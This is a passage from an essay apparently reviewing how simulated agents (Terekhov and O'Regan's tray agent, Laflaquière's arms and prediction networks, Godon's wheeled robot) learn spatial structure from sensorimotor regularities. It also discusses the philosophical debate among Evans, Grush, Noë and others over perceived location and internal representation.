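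The pairs also combine as displacements do. Applying *φ* twice (0→1→4, 1→4→9 and 4→9→16) gives 0→4, 1→9 and 4→16, the pairs the agent would find if the scene shifted two positions at once. Reversing the arrows gives a shift to the left. Because the tray has ends, a shift to the right followed by a shift to the left returns the readings 0, 1, 4 and 9 to themselves but leaves 16 without a partner, even though the scene is back where it started. The *φ* functions therefore do not strictly form a group, although the displacements they represent do.

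In *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019, first presented at a conference in 2014), Terekhov and O'Regan derive distances from the pairs. They define the length of a *φ* as the largest change it makes to any muscle reading. The distance between two readings is then the length of the *φ* that leads from one to the other. In the example, a shift of one has length 7, so readings 0 and 1 are as far apart as readings 9 and 16, as they should be. Shifts of two, three and four have lengths 12, 15 and 16. Equal shifts now have equal lengths, but a shift of two has length 12 when it should have length 14, twice that of a shift of one.

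They then used multidimensional scaling, a standard technique for arranging points so that the gaps between them fit a table of distances as closely as possible. A least-squares fit for the example puts the five readings at −10, −5.4, 0, 5.4 and 10. The gaps are 4.6, 5.4, 5.4 and 4.6, far more even than 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their own simulated agent had two light sensors fixed side by side and a proprioceptor with a very uneven response. After 191 displacements, its rescaled readings closely followed the sensor's true position.

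Terekhov and O'Regan call their algorithm ad hoc. They had the agent look for matches and list them, but did not explain how an agent would come to do this unprompted. They suggest, as they did in *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013), that organisms look for an economical description of their sensory and motor signals. One *φ* describes the same displacement in every scene, so an agent could store less by keeping it.

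### Displacement, medium and relative position

The main simulation in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* is two-dimensional. A square retina slides inside a square tray but cannot turn. It has nine randomly placed photoreceptors, and eight proprioceptors scattered unevenly over the body respond to its position. In a plane above the agent, 200 lights sit at random points. The agent moved the retina over a grid of 201 by 201 positions, jumped to a new location and scanned again. It then paired the proprioceptor readings from the two scans wherever all nine photoreceptors gave nearly the same values. The pairs from each jump form a function, and repeating the procedure for a regular grid of jumps produced 8,281 different functions.

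All the changes in these runs were rigid. In pilot runs, the lights also stretched or squeezed along one axis as they shifted. The resulting functions had less than 3% as many pairs as a rigid displacement gives, and they varied with the particular lights. An agent could therefore discard any *φ* with few pairs, without being told which changes were rigid.

Terekhov and O'Regan then tested whether the functions could serve as spatial concepts, starting with displacement. The agent saw a circle of lights move and worked out the *φ* for that movement. It then saw a circle, square, triangle or star move, and had to judge whether the displacement was the same. It could do this by comparing the two functions, even though the photoreceptors' signals changed quite differently for different shapes.

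In the second test, the agent had to treat space as an unchanging medium to separate the effects of its own movement from a change in the scene. The agent jumped to a new place while a circle of lights stretched or shrank by up to 50% along one axis. It searched its stored functions for the one that best accounted for the new input, and if the remaining error was small, it judged that the scene had not changed. The raw signals are unreliable for this judgment because they can make a shift look like a deformation, or a deformation look like a tiny shift.

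The third test was about relative position, which should not depend on the route. The agent first found the *φ* for a direct jump. In a new scene, it travelled along a path of two, three or four segments, found a *φ* for each segment, and combined them. If the combined function was close enough to the direct one, the agent counted the two journeys as leading to the same relative position. This is the first result in this line of research that resembles a notion of position rather than of movement.

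The experimenters used the true displacements to choose how large an error the agent should tolerate in these tests. In the displacement test, for example, they set the threshold so that the agent would accept 90% of displacements that differed by less than 0.005 of the retina's range. A naive agent would have to find a suitable threshold another way.

The agent also starts with several advantages. It can distinguish muscle readings from light readings, it has as much memory as it needs, and it can scan its whole range before and after every jump while the world stays still. Its muscle readings correspond one-to-one with the sensor's positions in the body. (Terekhov and O'Regan note that an agent on legs would need a better algorithm, because repeating the same leg movement takes the body to new places.) The agent ends with 8,281 lists of paired muscle readings. These lists contain nothing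 about any scene, so the agent has learned about displacement in general but has no lasting record of where any particular light is.

### An agent that lives among sounds

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* also describes an agent that cannot move through space. Its world consists of continuous notes and chords, and it has a single hair cell, which vibrates most strongly when a note matches the cell's own frequency. The agent can change that frequency by stiffening or relaxing the cell, and a proprioceptor registers the stiffness.

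The agent scans by tuning the cell through its range and recording how strongly it vibrates. If the chord changes key, the pattern of strong and weak responses moves to other tunings, and the agent pairs the old tunings with the new. Suppose a chord with notes at 200, 250 and 300 hertz goes up an octave. The agent pairs the tuning for 200 hertz with the one for 400, 250 with 500, and 300 with 600. The same pairing, *φ*, works for any other chord that goes up an octave. Transposition is this agent's rigid displacement, the musical scale is its unchanging medium, and the interval between two versions of a chord is their relative position. Terekhov and O'Regan compare a piece of music, for such an agent, to a silent film in which objects appear, move and disappear.

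They conclude that a notion of space does not require physical space. They also suggest that our impression of space may be "nothing but a gross oversimplification" produced by our perceptual systems, and that physical space may not exist. The first conclusion follows from their conditions for constructing *φ*. The agent's input must depend on some variable that the agent can change and register. The environment must often change in ways that affect that variable in the same way whatever else is present, and these changes must form a group. Both physical space and pitch meet these conditions, so an agent cannot tell from its *φ* functions alone which of the two it lives in.

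The further suggestion has much less support. Whether the conditions can be met depends heavily on the world outside the agent. If every change in the world scrambled the input in a new way, the agent would find few matches to record, and no *φ* would work in a second scene, much as happened with the stretched lights. In the sound world, pitch satisfies the conditions whether or not an agent is listening. The sound agent correctly registers that its surroundings contain patterns that keep their form as they shift along one dimension. Terekhov and O'Regan call its spatial knowledge "incorrect" because that dimension is not physical space, but the agent has no belief about what the dimension is made of. The argument therefore gives us reason to think that *φ* functions reflect a real structure outside the agent, but it leaves open what that structure is.

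### Many postures and one point of view

Unlike the tray agent, a person can put a finger in the same place with many arm postures, for example by holding the fingertip still while moving the elbow. An agent with this kind of arm has to discover which postures put the finger in the same place before it can learn about displacements between places.

*Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) explains the solution with two motors that push a sensor along the same line. The sensor's position is the sum of the two commands, so (0, 4), (1, 3) and (2, 2) all put it at position 4. In any one scene, all three give the same sensory input, though that input differs between scenes. The agent groups commands whose inputs match in every scene, and the paper calls each group a "point of view".

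The agent then needs to know which points of view are neighbours, so it computes the Hausdorff distance between their groups of commands. It measures the distance from each command in one group to the nearest command in the other, repeats this in the other direction, and keeps the largest result. On a graph with one motor on each axis, the commands for position 4 form a sloping line. The commands for position 5 form a parallel line 0.71 units away, and the line for position 6 is 1.41 units from the line for position 4. The groups are therefore ordered along one dimension, although the agent has two motors.

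Laflaquière and colleagues applied this to a simulated arm with three segments and four motorized joints, carrying a retina with six light-sensitive cells. The arm moves in a plane, so two numbers give the retina's position and one gives its orientation. The agent tried 2,500 postures in front of ten lights and built a group of about 100 equivalent postures for each posture. Together the groups formed a plane times a circle, a space in which each point of the plane has its own circle of points. The points of the plane correspond to the retina's positions, and the circle at each point corresponds to its orientations there, because a full turn brings the retina back to the same point of view.

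The agent stores the groups and the distances between them. As with the tray agent, neither depends on the scene. They let the agent ignore redundant postures when it explores a new scene. With ten settings per dimension, it would need 1,000 looks to cover the three dimensions of its points of view, instead of the 10,000 needed to cover its four joints.

Laflaquière and colleagues assume that the agent has a drive to find structure in its experience and to represent it economically. They also let the program find each group using the arm's Jacobian, a table of how the retina responds to small movements of each joint. A naive agent wouldn't have this table. They say they used it only to speed up the simulation, and that an earlier neural network of theirs had learned from the raw signals.

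### Separating place from other changes

A point of view can change even when nothing has moved. For example, if an eye can widen its pupil, each pupil width gives a different point of view from the same spot. The agent in *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses Poincaré's compensation to select the spatial changes. A change in point of view is spatial if, in every scene, some change in the environment would have had the same effect on the input.

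The same kind of arm now faced a rigid object made of ten lights. The object moved on a grid, and sometimes its lights changed arrangement while it stayed in place. After each change, the arm searched for a posture that restored the previous input. It found one for 648 of the object's positions. The search failed for one other position, and the rest were out of reach or in a central area that the program excluded. The retina had the same orientation in all the compensating postures. Because the object never turned, turning the retina never compensated for anything, so the agent did not count turning as spatial.

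When the program mapped the points of view using the distances between them, it produced a tube. The retina had covered a ring-shaped area, which has the same topology as a tube because either can stretch into the other without tearing. The agent had therefore correctly captured which places were next to each other, but its distances were wrong because they came from joint angles. A given turn of the joints moves the retina a long way in some postures and hardly at all in others.

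The agent corrected the distances by using the object's movements as a standard of length. When the object moves once after the agent has looked at it from many points of view, the agent finds, for each point of view, the movement that restores the old input. All these movements compensate for the same displacement, so they must be equally long. The program set each of them to their average length, redrew the map, and repeated the process ten times. The same reasoning applies to the squared readings, where the changes 0→1 and 9→16 must count as equal because one shift of the scene produces both.

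After the correction, the map was nearly a flat copy of the area the retina had covered. Laflaquière and colleagues tested it by having the agent plan the shortest route between the two points of view in each of three random pairs. With the new map, the retina travelled almost straight, whereas straight routes on the old map had made it travel in curves.

The agent still doesn't have the full geometry of the plane. Its map matches the real area only up to an affine transformation, which may slant the area or stretch it more in one direction than another, but keeps straight lines straight and equal steps in the same direction equal. The agent can't learn from the compensations that a step forwards is as long as a step sideways. It can compare the two only by the average distance in joint angles. If an object turned, the same length would lie first in one direction and then in another, and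 Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that such turns could supply the missing comparison. However, their correction would not work for turns as it stands, because the movement that compensates for a turn is longer when the retina is farther from the centre of the turn.

The program again took a shortcut by calculating the compensating postures from the arm's geometry and the object's true displacement, so the agent never had to search for them. The simulation is good evidence that the regularities exist and contain enough information to build the map, but much weaker evidence that an agent could find them in a reasonable time.

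Ordinary scenes would be harder still. If one object among many moves and the arm follows it, all the stationary objects shift on the retina, so the old input never fully returns. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest looking for compensation in parts of the input, such as a small patch of the retina. They also say an agent may not need to draw a map at all. In their view, it needs to be able to predict, for instance, that each of a certain set of commands would leave the present input unchanged.

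### Spatial structure from prediction

In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018) trained a neural network only to predict its next sensory input. The first part of the network encodes each motor state as a short list of numbers. The second part receives the codes for the current and next motor states, along with the current sensory input, and predicts the next input. Training reduces the prediction error without directly constraining the codes.

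One of their test worlds is a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each with four sensory values that change smoothly from cell to cell. The sensor can reach a section of 5 by 5 cells. The sensor's two coordinates are the square roots of two motor values, which extends the squared reading from the earlier example to two dimensions. A third motor does nothing. The other world is a room containing simple shapes, which a three-segment arm explores with ten distance sensors.

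In each world, they trained networks on three million pairs of successive experiences, under three conditions:

- When the surroundings moved in the middle of each pair, the network could not predict well, and its code bore no clear relation to the sensor's position.
- When the surroundings never moved, it predicted accurately. Its code gave motor states that put the sensor in the same place the same numbers, and it kept neighbouring places together, but the distances were distorted.
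- When the surroundings moved only between pairs, it predicted accurately, and its code matched the sensor's position almost perfectly, up to an affine transformation.

These results fit the earlier analysis. An agent can learn which places are neighbours if the world stays still while the agent moves, but to learn distances, it also needs the world to shift at other times. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, state these as two formal conditions. They call the resulting structure egocentric because it gives the sensor's position relative to the agent's own base.

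An even code could help prediction. In shifting surroundings, the sensor may meet the same change of input whether a motor value goes from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 16. If the code represents both as the same step, the predicting part can treat them as one case and apply what it learns from one to the other. But it could in theory also learn to work with a distorted code, as long as no information was missing. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz leave open why training produces an even code.

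The network needs neither a library of *φ* functions nor an instruction to look for matches. Instead, the designers train it to reduce its prediction error. They also choose the motor states at random from the whole range and decide when the surroundings move. After training, the network has only its connection weights. When the surroundings have shifted, it must infer the sensor's position relative to them from the present input, then predict what lies a step away. Its weights must therefore carry information about those particular surroundings, which the tray agent's lists did not.

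### Movements as rearrangements of the input

In Laflaquière's simulations, the agent's base is fixed, so a given posture always puts the sensor in the same place. A robot on wheels can have the same posture in two rooms and receive different inputs. *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction* (Godon, Argentieri and Gas, 2020) therefore describes what the agent does at each step instead of its posture.

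At first, their agent can tell whether two actions are the same and whether two sensor values are equal, including values from different pixels, but not whether one value is larger than another or close to it. It receives no separate signals about its posture.

Four light cells on a ring might face outwards at right angles to each other and read 5, 2, 8 and 1. After a quarter turn, each cell faces where its neighbour faced before, and the readings become 2, 8, 1 and 5. The same turn shifts every reading by one cell in any room that stays still. Godon and colleagues call an action "conservative" if its only effect is that the sensors swap the places they face. The agent can predict the result of such an action by rearranging its current input.

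They prove that these rearrangements combine in the same way as the actions. For example, two quarter turns make a half turn, so applying the quarter-turn rearrangement twice gives the half-turn rearrangement. In mathematical terms, the two groups are isomorphic. An agent that has learned a few rearrangements can therefore work out how its movements combine without carrying out the combinations.

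In the simulation, a wheeled robot has a 10-by-10-pixel camera pointed at a picture on the ceiling. It has seven actions: staying put, moving one pixel's width in each of four directions, and making a quarter turn either way. For each action, the robot starts by treating every pixel's old value as a possible source of every pixel's new value. Each time it performs the action, it rules out the pairings in which the two values differ. In one run, about seven repetitions of each action were enough. Across many starting points under another picture, fewer than four were enough in over 66% of cases, but under one nearly uniform patch, the robot needed 17 on average.

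The robot combined the rearrangements and found that moving left undoes moving right, that forwards and then left is the same as left and then forwards, and that four quarter turns bring it back to its original orientation. The virtual rat could not detect these differences between turning and shifting. When the experimenters took away the robot's leftward movement, it found that it could instead turn clockwise, back up and turn anticlockwise. It ended up with a table for each action and a graph of how the actions combine. It had no record of the picture and could not predict what would come into view at the edge of the camera.

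Godon and colleagues call the use of their framework on real robots an open question. The simulated camera has no noise, but a single faulty reading from a real one could make the robot rule out a correct pairing, which it would never restore. Real actions also vary from one attempt to the next, and the framework leaves out the momentum of a moving body. They propose replacing the yes-or-no pairings with probabilities.

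The tray, the arm and the predicting network are simulations too, and the experiment with the physical dummy head did not test any notion of place. Terekhov and O'Regan expect learning *φ* functions in more dimensions to take much more data, and say a robot might have to accept less precision. Laflaquière and colleagues think a long period of exploration may be unavoidable, and note that children's spatial reasoning remains immature until age six to ten.

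## From sensorimotor regularities to perceiving where things are

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network could predict what its sensor would meet one step away, but that is no reason to think anything seemed to it to be "over there". When a person hears a twig snap behind her, she hears the sound as coming from a place some distance away. Someone could sort sounds correctly without hearing them this way. In a passage that the philosopher Rick Grush quotes in *Skill and Spatial Content*, Gareth Evans imagines a person who calls sounds "left" or "right" by noticing which ear they reach first, and for whom the words have no spatial meaning.

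Evans, Grush and Alva Noë each try to explain what such a person lacks in terms of movement, but they disagree about what a perceiver has to know about movement.

### Hearing a sound on the left

Evans holds that people hear sounds in egocentric terms, as up or down, left or right, in front or behind, and that these terms get their meaning partly from what people do. Having the information that a sound is on the left "at least partly consists in being disposed to do various things", such as turning left to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, which Grush co-wrote, Evans starts from a sensory channel that carries information about an object but doesn't yet tell the subject where the object is. That information gains spatial meaning when it disposes the subject to act in suitable ways.

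This resembles Poincaré's remark about localizing an object by the movements that would reach it. In a passage reproduced on The Net Advance of Physics, a website hosted at MIT, he adds that one parry can guard against several different blows. But Poincaré described such movements by their muscular sensations, whereas Evans uses ordinary descriptions such as "walking forward two feet", because indefinitely many patterns of muscle activity can take a hand or a body to the same spot.

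An obvious objection is that a sound on the left doesn't make people do anything in particular. In the 1960s, the psychologist J. G. Taylor identified perception with readiness for action, and the philosopher Mohan Matthen later objected that there is no such thing as the proper response to what we perceive. Grush answers by separating the type of action from its details. The listener may look, approach or run when the twig snaps, but the sound determines which way she must turn to look and which way is away. Only these details matter for where the sound seems to be. Briscoe (2009) makes the same conditional explicit in *Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception*: to perceive a thing's location is to have a practical grasp of which way one would have reason to move if one intended to move towards it.

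"Egocentric" need not mean "measured from one point in the body". Briscoe uses Christopher Peacocke's example of someone who faces Buckingham Palace squarely, then turns their body to the right while keeping their face towards the palace. The palace now looks differently placed, although the field of view is the same. An object can also look closer to the right hand than to the left. In *Nothing to it*, Gallagher (2026) argues that the bodily "zero-point" from which philosophers often measure egocentric space is a misleading abstraction.

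Evans also thought that hearing, touch and sight must share one egocentric space, "because there is only one behavioural space". Turning left towards a sound is the same action as turning left towards a light. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, would recognize them by sight if he became able to see. Because he held that the senses share one space, Evans answered yes, provided that the man's new visual experience was spatial at all. Some readers doubt Evans's argument for a single egocentric space, and *The structure of egocentric space* shares their suspicions, although it agrees with him that there is only one such space.

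### A plate seen at an angle

Noë's account starts from how things look. *Bodily skill and internal representation in sensorimotor perception* (Silverman, 2017) gives the example of a round dinner plate that looks elliptical from an angle. Noë calls this look a perspectival property. The plate's perspectival shape is that of the flat patch, at right angles to the line of sight, that would just block it from view. For a distant plate tilted 60 degrees from face-on, this patch is half as high as it is wide. If the viewer stands up and leans over the plate, the ellipse becomes rounder, and if she crouches, it thins towards a line. To see the plate as round is to understand, in practice, that its look would change in this way.

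This differs from the knowledge Evans requires, which is knowledge of which movement would bring a given result. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, insists that seeing depends on grasping the sensory effects of movement, not on being able to use vision to guide movement. Grush illustrates the difference with a weak chess player, who may recognize that a series of moves will force checkmate once someone shows it to her, yet be unable to find those moves herself.

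Noë's critics say that a tilted coin looks like a disc with one edge nearer than the other, and that nothing about it looks like an upright ellipse. The Stanford entry supports them with evidence that shading, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images all affect how much depth an object appears to have. This evidence counts against Noë's claim that perspectival properties are "perceptually basic", though the way a plate's outline changes could still help people see that it is round.

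A bigger difficulty for explaining spatial perception is that perspectival shape, such as an ellipse on a plane at right angles to the line of sight, is already spatial. Noë's account may explain how people get from perspectival shape to real shape, but it can't explain how anything came to look spatial in the first place. O'Regan and Noë's original version is better placed to explain this, because its dependencies hold between movement and raw stimulation. Schellenberg (2007) adds in *Action and Self-Location in Perception* that to perceive an object's own shape, a perceiver must represent her location as the one from which she would act on the object.

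### Nodding in time, and Grush's emulator

Grush first defended Evans with an example about rhythm. A person can read her pulse rate from a heart monitor's digital readout or feel the pulse in her neck. The readout is more exact, but she can wave her hand in time with the beat only if she feels it. Grush then imagines a man, Fourier, who feels a slowly pulsing electric current as steady warmth that increases when the pulse speeds up. Fourier can tell fast pulses from slow ones, but if he can't nod along, Grush doubts that he feels them as pulses. Grush argues that an experience is likewise spatial because it cues skills such as turning and reaching, which the perceiver must have but needn't use.

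In a 2007 revision, Grush distinguished forming dispositions to act from emulation, two abilities that had been conflated under the term "skill". An emulator is an internal process that receives a copy of a motor command and predicts its effects. It can substitute for late or missing feedback, and it can run without any movement, as when someone imagines turning a key.

Although the emulator is the new part, Grush's account relies mainly on the dispositions. Like the weak chess player, I could know what will happen if I turn my head without knowing how to face the twig. The Stanford entry outlines how a brain might form the dispositions. Suppose a light is straight ahead of the nose. The eyes may point straight at it, or they may point 20 degrees to the right, so that the light falls 20 degrees to the left of the gaze. The retinal signals differ, but a reach has to go the same way. In Grush's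 model, the brain learns a set of functions that group together combinations of posture and stimulation like these two. It also has a set of weights for each type of action. Multiplying the functions' values by the weights for reaching gives the details of a reach, and multiplying them by the weights for turning the head gives the details of a turn.

An emulator that predicts how the body and its surroundings will change is a transition model, so Grush's full theory does not explain how an agent could perceive space without one. But if the dispositions carry the spatial content, an agent with no emulator could still hear a sound on its left, though it would be worse at anticipating and imagining. *Explaining "spatial purport of perception"* (2020), which takes up Grush's term for the felt side of egocentric representation, argues that his model has considerable shortcomings and proposes a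 prediction-based account instead.

### Does the account assume space?

All of these accounts describe movements in spatial words, which invites the charge that they go round in a circle. Laid out in steps, the charge is:

1. To perceive where a thing is, according to the account, is to know certain dependencies between movement and sensation.
2. These are dependencies on movements in particular directions. (When the eye turns left, the image slides right.)
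3. Directions are spatial.
4. So nobody can know the dependencies without already having a grasp of space.
5. So the account assumes what it was meant to explain.

Susan Hurley raised a version of this objection to accounts that draw the content of perception from action. She called their mistake "the myth of the giving", arguing that if it is puzzling how a sound can seem to be on the left, it is just as puzzling how an intention can be an intention to turn left. Evans's view avoids her objection because he thought that inputs and outputs acquire spatial meaning together, as parts of one network, and not that action has it first and passes it on to perception. But his view doesn't explain how the network as a whole comes to be about space.

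Lenay and Steiner, in *Beyond the internalism/externalism debate*, find a circularity in Poincaré's own project. If the actions that give rise to space are movements, they are already spatial. Poincaré avoided this problem by starting from the feelings that accompany actions, which have no spatial meaning of their own. Lenay and Steiner object to this solution because they think it leaves the subject calculating a second space inside her head, from two lists of sensations, that is distinct from the space she moves in.

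In one experiment, participants who were blind or blindfolded held a light-sensitive cell in one hand. A vibrator switched on whenever enough light entered a cone of about 20 degrees in front of the cell, and otherwise stayed off. Although a single on-off signal has no spatial layout, after several minutes of moving the arm and wrist, people could tell the direction of a lamp and roughly how far away it was.

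The geometry explains how this is possible. Let the lamp be straight ahead of the shoulder at distance *L*, and let the wrist be *x* to the side and *y* forward. If the hand has to point at an angle *θ* back towards the midline to find the lamp, then

*L* = *y* + *x*/tan *θ*.

With a 60-centimetre arm held 30 degrees off to one side, *x* is 30 centimetres and *y* is 52. A lamp one metre away requires an angle of 32 degrees, and a lamp three metres away only 7. Each distance therefore has its own rule connecting the arm's angle to the wrist's. If the arm and hand stay locked in line, there is no such rule, and only the lamp's direction is available.

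Lenay and Steiner conclude that the participant's space and her movements arise together. At first she only waves an arm about, and she comes to understand her actions as shifts and turns just as she begins to perceive the lamp. They accept that this requires a body with some extent, but they describe that extent as a capacity to act, which becomes a measurable size only afterwards, when the arm and the distance to the lamp can each be used to measure the other.

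This is a convincing description of how people learn to use the device, but a weaker answer to the charge of circularity. The participants were adults who had known about space all their lives, as Lenay and Steiner acknowledge, so the experiment shows how people who already know about space locate a lamp in it.

Philipona and colleagues' simulations, which Lenay and Steiner mention only in a footnote as following Poincaré, offer a more direct answer, which is to reject step 4. We describe the dependencies in terms of left and right because we can see the rat's head and the lights, but this doesn't show that the agent itself needs spatial concepts. The algorithm found the six dimensions of rigid displacement from signals that were not labeled with directions.

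The same approach can help with a problem Evans raised. He doubted that anyone could translate "reaching to the left" into a description of muscle activity, because too many muscle patterns would count. Laflaquière and colleagues' simulated arm grouped postures as equivalent when their sensory inputs matched, so an agent could in principle arrive at something like "reaching to that spot" without starting from a spatial description.

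Part of the circularity objection survives. Noë's perspectival shapes are spatial from the start, and scrambling the inputs won't change that. The unlabelled method also achieves less than the name for its result suggests. Terekhov and O'Regan's sound agent found a structure of displacements in musical pitch, so having such a structure can't be all there is to perceiving *space*. And an agent that has recovered the structure may still, like the rat, have no way to aim at anything. The objection fails against the claim that an agent can *learn* the structure of displacements from signals without spatial labels, but it still has force against any account in spatial terms that is offered as a full analysis of what it is to perceive a place.

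### People who cannot move and things nobody can reach

A person sitting still can see where the door is, which seems to be a problem for a theory that treats perceiving as something people do. In *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, O'Regan and Degenaar reply that potential action is enough. A jeweller holding still while soldering a ring is exercising a skill, and so is a dancer pausing in the middle of a dance. They argue that the perceiver has to be "tuned" to what would happen if she moved. For this, the brain only needs a way to check whether a certain law applies, not a list of every possible movement and its result, which might be endless. For the hand-held light cell, the law would be the rule that links arm and wrist at a given distance.

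The reply is partly right, since people keep their abilities when they aren't using them. But if two people are motionless and one hears the twig on her left while the other hears it on her right, they must differ in some way at that moment, and the difference has to lie in what their nervous systems are ready to do. Whether that readiness is an internal representation is a separate dispute. Potential action also can't replace information that was never gathered. Lenay and Steiner's participants lost the lamp as soon as they stopped moving because a single on-off signal gave them too little information, whereas an eye at rest still receives a whole pattern of light.

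Paralysis is a harder case for sensorimotor accounts, but Noë points out that quadriplegic people move their eyes and head, get about in wheelchairs, and understand how movement affects what they see. His reply covers most actual cases, including many people who have never walked. Someone paralysed from birth who can move her eyes can learn how the scene shifts with each glance, and turning the eyes towards a thing counts as a spatial skill by Grush's standard.

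The accounts make different predictions about a person who has never been able to move anything, even her eyes. Noë considers someone who can feel touch but is deaf, blind and without any sense of her own posture or movement. If another person pressed a warm spoon against her thigh, he suggests, she would feel warmth but could not place it, even on her own body. On Grush's later theory, by contrast, damage in the spinal cord or brain stem need not affect spatial perception directly, as long as the cortex can still produce the values from which it would build a movement. Whether a cortex could learn to do this without ever having moved a limb depends on how much of the wiring is innate. If the wiring is innate, the person would have knowledge of movements she has never made, and it would be odd to call that knowledge a bodily skill.

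Grush's earlier paper makes the bolder claim. He describes Hugh, whose eye muscles are paralysed and who has worn goggles since birth that show him moving shapes and colours unaffected by anything he does. Grush holds that Hugh would see red and blue, but not as being *anywhere*. To make this easier to believe, he compares Hugh with Toni, a blind woman who has used a sonar headset all her life. She hears a particular pitch and loudness as an object at a particular distance, and can't imagine hearing it otherwise, while the rest of us hear only a note. The comparison shows that a quality can acquire spatial meaning it lacks for most people, but not that colours could lose theirs. Grush allows that Hugh might tell circles from squares, much as we tell violins from trumpets, but many readers will find it hard to see how he could do that without seeing any shape.

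We can perceive a star's direction even though we can't reach it, because we can look at it or point to it. This isn't enough to perceive its distance, since a star and the light of a distant aircraft may require exactly the same eye movement. Noë's kind of knowledge explains distance better than Evans's. Trees slide past as we walk and houses look larger as we approach them, but a star does neither. This lack of change shows that the star is far away but doesn't show how far, which is about as much as we can tell with the naked eye.

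### The same dispositions with a different experience

Grush can accept that two people who are ready for exactly the same movements and expect exactly the same results might still experience qualities such as warmth and colour differently. If Fourier could nod in time with the current, he would perceive it as pulsing, however warm it felt. But Grush can't accept that two such people might differ in where things seem to be, because on his view their dispositions to move and expect results determine that.

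In a remark that Briscoe quotes, Evans concedes that evolution could have produced useful links between input and behaviour long before there was "a conscious subject of experience". His example was blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things that they say they can't see. So for Evans, the links cannot be sufficient for experience. His theory, like Briscoe's and Grush's after it, is about what makes an experience spatial, given that there is an experience. The work of Philipona, Terekhov and Laflaquière concerns only what an agent can discriminate, predict and do, and all of its results would stand if the agents experienced nothing.

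Noë, like O'Regan and Degenaar, has the more ambitious aim of explaining experience itself. All three think the two people are impossible, because if their patterns of engagement were the same, nothing in their experience could differ. O'Regan and Degenaar compare the idea that the brain generates experience to the old belief in a vital spirit, which biologists gave up when they stopped treating life as a substance. They present this as a bet that the same tactic will work for experience. Lenay and Steiner also try to explain experience, using first-person reports, but they can accept that a person's experience never changes without some change in her brain. They deny only that the brain alone constitutes experience.

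## Is knowledge of sensorimotor dependencies itself an internal model?

The two motionless listeners who hear the twig in different places must differ in what their nervous systems are ready to do. Sensorimotor theorists describe this readiness as knowledge of how input would change with movement. That knowledge could be a bodily ability, like riding a bicycle (the skill reading), or an internal representation of the sensorimotor dependencies (the representational reading). If the representational reading is right, sensorimotor accounts replace one kind of internal model with another rather than doing without one.

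O'Regan's own papers support both answers. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë wrote that "the only pictorial or 3D version required is the real outside version". His later papers with Terekhov and with Laflaquière describe a learner that looks for an economical way to represent or describe its sensory and motor signals. Both claims can be true, because a perceiver could leave the details of a scene outside and still keep an internal record of how input changes with movement. O'Regan and Noë came close to this view when they wrote that the brain records the dependencies that go with each visual attribute it meets, much as a missile might store programs for following different kinds of plane. When critics called them behaviourists, they replied that the brain must also form concepts from the dependencies and manipulate them, "as might be done in an expert system or AI device".

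### Four things called a model

For the cup on the table, the most familiar kind of internal model would be a picture of the scene or a map with coordinates for the cup and everything near it. O'Regan and Noë reject this kind of model.

People also use the word "representation" for an inner state that merely varies with something outside. For example, neuroscientists often say that a neuron represents a vertical edge if it fires whenever such an edge falls on one part of the retina, though the neuron may do nothing when no edge is there.

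A record of how input changes with movement might contain the entry that turning the eye one degree to the left slides the image one degree to the right. This holds for whatever the eye is looking at, so the entry doesn't need to mention a particular object, such as a cup. A transition model does more, because an agent can run it with its eyes shut, starting each prediction from the last predicted state.

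The definition of an internal representation gives two tests: whether the state can be used when the thing it represents is absent, and whether it can be wrong. A third test is whether the state guides what the agent does. Lee and Millar (2025), in *Mechanisms of skilful interaction*, describe a stricter standard for states that work like maps. The state's structure must match that of the thing it represents, and a closer match must make the agent's behaviour more successful. The agent must also be able to correct the state after a failure, as a mountaineer might correct a map after getting lost. A simple edge detector meets neither standard, because it can't stand in for an edge that is no longer there.

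### Testing the rat and the tray agent

Philipona and colleagues' virtual rat finished with six motor commands that moved its head rigidly. If the program stored these commands, it could issue them in the dark and the head would still move rigidly. The commands could also become wrong if the link between the motor outputs and one eye changed. The same command might then turn that eye relative to the head, and no movement of the lights would cancel the effect. The program could discover this by repeating its measurements. But the rat has no use for the commands, because the program stops once it has found them and the rat never has to follow a light or reach for anything. Only the experimenters use the number six. The rat therefore has a record that could serve as a representation if it had a task.

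The tray agent's *φ* functions, the lists of paired muscle readings it stores for each displacement, do better. The agent used the function stored for a direct jump to judge a later journey by another route, so the function was useful after the jump was over. If the proprioceptors drifted, the stored pairs would be wrong. The functions also combine as displacements do, which is the kind of structural match that Lee and Millar's standard requires. They guided the agent's judgments, although none of the tests required it to go anywhere as a result.

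A *φ* function combined with a scan of the scene is a transition model, though the function alone is not. In the earlier five-position example, the agent recorded light levels of 70, 25, 50 and 95 at muscle readings 0, 1, 4 and 9. Using the function for a shift of one position, it can predict before the shift that the same levels will appear at readings 1, 4, 9 and 16. It can't predict the level at reading 0, where something new comes into range. The function provides the mapping between readings, which applies to any scene, and the scan provides the light levels in this one.

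So in at least one worked-out case, knowledge of sensorimotor dependencies is an internal representation of displacement, though not of any scene. This doesn't settle whether the same is true of people. The tray agent has lists because its designers wrote a program that makes them, and a nervous system might have the same knowledge in another form.

### Arguments for the representational reading

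Several commentaries published with O'Regan and Noë's article defended internal representations. Niebur (2001), in *Sensorimotor contingencies do not replace internal representations*, agrees that there is no movie screen in the head and that the brain leaves much visual detail in the world, but he objects to giving up internal representations altogether. His main evidence is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery in the early 1960s that cells in the visual cortex fire at different rates depending on the orientation of a line. Niebur considers this pattern of firing part of the brain's representation of the line, and he argues that sensorimotor dependencies are built into such representations.

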